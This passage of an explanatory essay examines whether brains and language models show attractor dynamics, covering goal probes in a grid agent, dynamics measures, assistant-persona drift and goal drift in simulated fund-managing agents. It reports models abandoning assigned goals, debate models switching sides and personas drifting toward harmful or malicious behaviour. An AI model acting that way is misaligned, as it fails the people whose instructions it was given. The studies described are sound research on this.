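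After the model had written its reasoning, probe accuracy on the map fell from about 75% to 60%, while accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Longer plans became harder to predict. Before the reasoning, a probe could predict the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by guessing, but it did less well afterwards.

In an attractor model, the goal should stay active until the agent reaches it. Here, the goal's location became harder to decode just before the agent acted. The agent can lose this information and still pursue the goal, because it sees the whole grid again before its next move. However, the information may still have been there in a changed form that the probes failed to read.

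Arghal and colleagues got weak results when they tried to change the agent's behaviour by replacing its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The chosen move changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or at the last word before the action. Replacing every layer at the description is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid. The result is consistent with an agent that rereads its surroundings, but it doesn't identify an internal goal that controls the move.

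### One measure for brains and language models

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* compares brains and language models by asking how much of the change in their activity comes from input. It fits the rule

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

to recordings, where x is a summary of the activity and u is the input. The input-driven share is the fraction of the variation in the next state that the input alone explains. The autonomous share is the additional fraction that the current state explains.

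Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats deciding whether to wait for a reward had an input-driven share of 0.10 and an autonomous share of 0.73. In monkeys navigating mentally between landmarks, the shares were 0.002 and 0.24. Five language models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights processed statements that required two linked facts. Their input-driven shares ranged from 0.48 to 0.56 and their autonomous shares from 0.26 to 0.33.

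The apparent contrast between brains driven by their own dynamics and language models driven by their input may partly reflect how the analysis described the input. It used two numbers per step for the rats and eight for the models. Reducing the description to two numbers for two of the models lowered their input-driven shares from 0.56 and 0.58 to 0.19 and 0.20, so both then counted as mainly autonomous. A less detailed description of the input explains less, and the method can attribute what it misses to the current state. Expanding the rats' input to eight numbers raised their input-driven share only from 0.086 to 0.138, so they still counted as mainly autonomous.

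The difference remains when eight numbers are used for both the rats and the models, but the two descriptions don't contain equal information. The rats' eight numbers all come from the timing and size of one offer, while the models' eight summarise the actual words. The tasks also differ, because a rat has to keep its choice ready for action and a model is finished once it has answered.

The preprint also tested for a change at the moment of decision. In rats judging clicks, activity decayed slightly more slowly after the animal committed to a choice, as expected from Luo and colleagues' work on the same recordings. The largest eigenvalue of A rose by a median of 0.016. The language models showed no significant rise as they wrote their answers, but the uncertainty intervals were between 0.5 and 2.9 wide, too wide to detect a rise as small as the rats'.

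### Why the matched networks matter more

The control experiment mentioned earlier isolates the effect of architecture by comparing recurrent and feedforward networks matched for accuracy. The author fixed the design and decision rule before measuring any dynamics. The networks had to judge which of two streams contained more clicks. In one version of the task the clicks continued until the end, and in the other a silent delay followed them. The three recurrent designs were a plain recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM, and the three feedforward designs were a simple layered network, a convolutional network and a small transformer. The author trained six copies of each design, giving 18 recurrent and 18 feedforward networks, and then repeated the experiment with a second set of networks.

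Accuracy was around 95% without the delay and 93% with it. The measure was again the change in the largest eigenvalue when a network committed to an answer. Each p-value below is the probability of a difference in the predicted direction at least as large as the one observed, if the two kinds of network did not differ.

| Comparison | Clicks until the end | Silent delay after the clicks |
|---|---|---|
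| 18 recurrent and 18 feedforward networks, first set | p = 0.013 | p = 0.00013 |
| Same comparison, timed by an ideal observer's commitment, first and second sets | p = 0.21 and 0.13 | p = 0.0026 and 0.00006 |
| Recurrent designs with a larger typical rise than every feedforward design | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The recurrent designs separate convincingly from the others only with the delay. Without the delay, the separation disappears if an ideal observer's commitment sets the timing, and the convolutional network showed a larger rise than two of the recurrent designs. Even with the delay, the comparison is of only three designs with three others. Because copies of one design are not independent examples of an architecture, the smallest possible p-value with so few designs is 0.05.

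Unlike the brain comparison, the control still supports a conclusion about architecture. Its networks perform the same task with the same accuracy, so their connections are the most plausible explanation for the difference in dynamics.

The equal accuracy matters at least as much for whether agents need recurrent or attractor dynamics. The recurrent networks had to hold their choice in their own state during the silence, while the feedforward networks still had the clicks in their input window. The small transformer thus read from a record instead of sustaining activity, as a language-model agent does with its instruction. The control also doesn't establish that the recurrent networks used attractors, because slower decay doesn't imply settling at a fixed point.

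### The assistant persona as a basin

Researchers nevertheless often describe language models, particularly their personalities, in terms of attractors. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to play 275 characters and recorded the average activity for each character. This activity varied most along a direction running from fantastical figures, such as ghosts and bards, to roles like the helpful assistant that developers train models to play. Coding and other well-defined tasks kept the models near the assistant end, but conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature made them drift away.

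Beckmann and Butlin propose that the assistant and a few other personas are basins of attraction, regions that a model tends to enter and resists leaving. One piece of evidence is that a model leaves the assistant region only under pressure from the conversation. Another is that training on different narrow tasks, such as giving bad medical advice or encouraging extreme sports, pushes models towards the same malicious persona. But this second finding is about how weights change during training, so it doesn't show that a model with fixed weights returns to a persona after a disturbance.

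Lu and colleagues prevented drift by limiting how far activity moved along the axis, which reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable. This shows that position along the axis affects behaviour. But the limit acted whenever activity left the normal range, so the experiment didn't test whether activity would return by itself. To show a basin, an experimenter would have to push the model away briefly, then observe it return without further intervention. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to the assistant persona, which suggests that any restoring force is weak.

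A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin points to a different explanation for why personas last. They used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had gradually begun to claim that it was conscious. Holding the model near the assistant end of the axis during its own replies barely changed its position on the axis while it was reading the user's words, so the persona did not seem to stay active between replies.

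The researchers then shifted the stored keys and values for the model's earlier replies by about 15% towards the assistant end, without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a language model every time. The model evidently recovers its persona using the stored keys and values from its past replies, much as it uses those from an instruction. The researchers tested only one conversation and describe the results as preliminary. The experiment doesn't rule out an attractor basin, because the edit might have been large enough to push the model out of one.

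A stable assistant persona could help an agent pursue goals in general, since an assistant tries to do what the user asks. But, like the lasting aggressive state in the mouse's hypothalamus, the persona doesn't specify an outcome.

### Conversations that converge

Two copies of a model talking to each other can repeatedly drift towards the same themes. Anthropic reported in 2025 that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, then to exchanges of symbols, a pattern it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for similar behaviour in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the topic's average.

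Conversations between copies of the same model started out alike and ended in a region typical of that model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, tended to comment on the conversation itself. The regions changed little when the team replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones or repeated some debates with different random seeds.

Ko and Geiping interpret any value above 1 on one of their measures as evidence that the regions are separate, but the measure can never fall below 1. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points, and that average equals the squared distance between the two centres plus both spreads. Two equally spread sets of end points that overlap completely would score 2, and half of the eight reported scores are below 2. The repeated runs are better evidence that each model has a characteristic ending.

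Pairing different models comes closer to a disturbance. On a scale from 0 (the model ends where it would with its own copy) to 1 (it ends where its partner would), Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Claude Haiku therefore resists being pulled, as a strong attractor would. But the partner keeps influencing the model until the last turn, and Ko and Geiping did not replace it with a copy of the model halfway through to test whether the model returned to its usual region.

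Convergence did not help the models follow their instructions. The team had assigned each model to support or oppose a statement, but the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral positions, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a statement came to support it. Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive throughout. If these endings are attractors, they are attractors of style, and they can pull an agent away from its assigned goal.

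### Goal drift

An agent can also depart from its instruction while working alone. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured this over more than 100,000 words and word fragments of text, and every agent they tested drifted to some extent. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models, which managed a simulated investment fund. The agent's instruction was to maximise profit, while messages from other people urged it to reduce emissions instead. The measure of drift at each step was

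drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget.

An agent that invests its whole budget in the right stocks scores 0, and one that invests a quarter of it in the wrong stocks and the rest in the right ones scores 0.25. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at 0 apart from small fluctuations.

Menon and colleagues then ran the closest thing to a test of whether a model returns to its goal after a disturbance. They gave the newer models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, with the original instruction still at the top, and let them continue for ten steps. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently went back to maximising profit. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without written reasoning mostly continued the drift, although neither had drifted in its own runs.

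The two GPT models recovered as a system with an attractor would, but the instruction was available throughout and could have produced the recovery at every step. By Khona and Fiete's criterion, a state sustained by input in this way stores nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with written reasoning, usually identified the right goal after taking over but still failed to pursue it fully. Fading memory would not explain these failures, because the goal persisted but did not properly govern the models' actions. The definition of goal-directed processing treats persistence and control of action as separate parts.

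In another test, the agent had to reduce emissions at first and switch to profit once it passed a threshold. GPT-4o-mini handled the 32 steps of the first phase and ten steps of the second, and then another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten further steps. The other models bought profitable stocks with new money but kept the old green ones, even though the instruction required them to use the whole budget. Drift was lower when the first phase lasted 16 steps. A long record of acting on one goal seems to make it harder for a model to act on another, perhaps because the model continues the pattern it reads.

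Such a record could work like an attractor, since each action in line with the old goal adds another example for the model to imitate. In a further experiment that fits this idea, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instruction to ask for low emissions. The models almost always followed one goal completely rather than mixing the two. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without written reasoning consistently kept to the old goal. With written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched.
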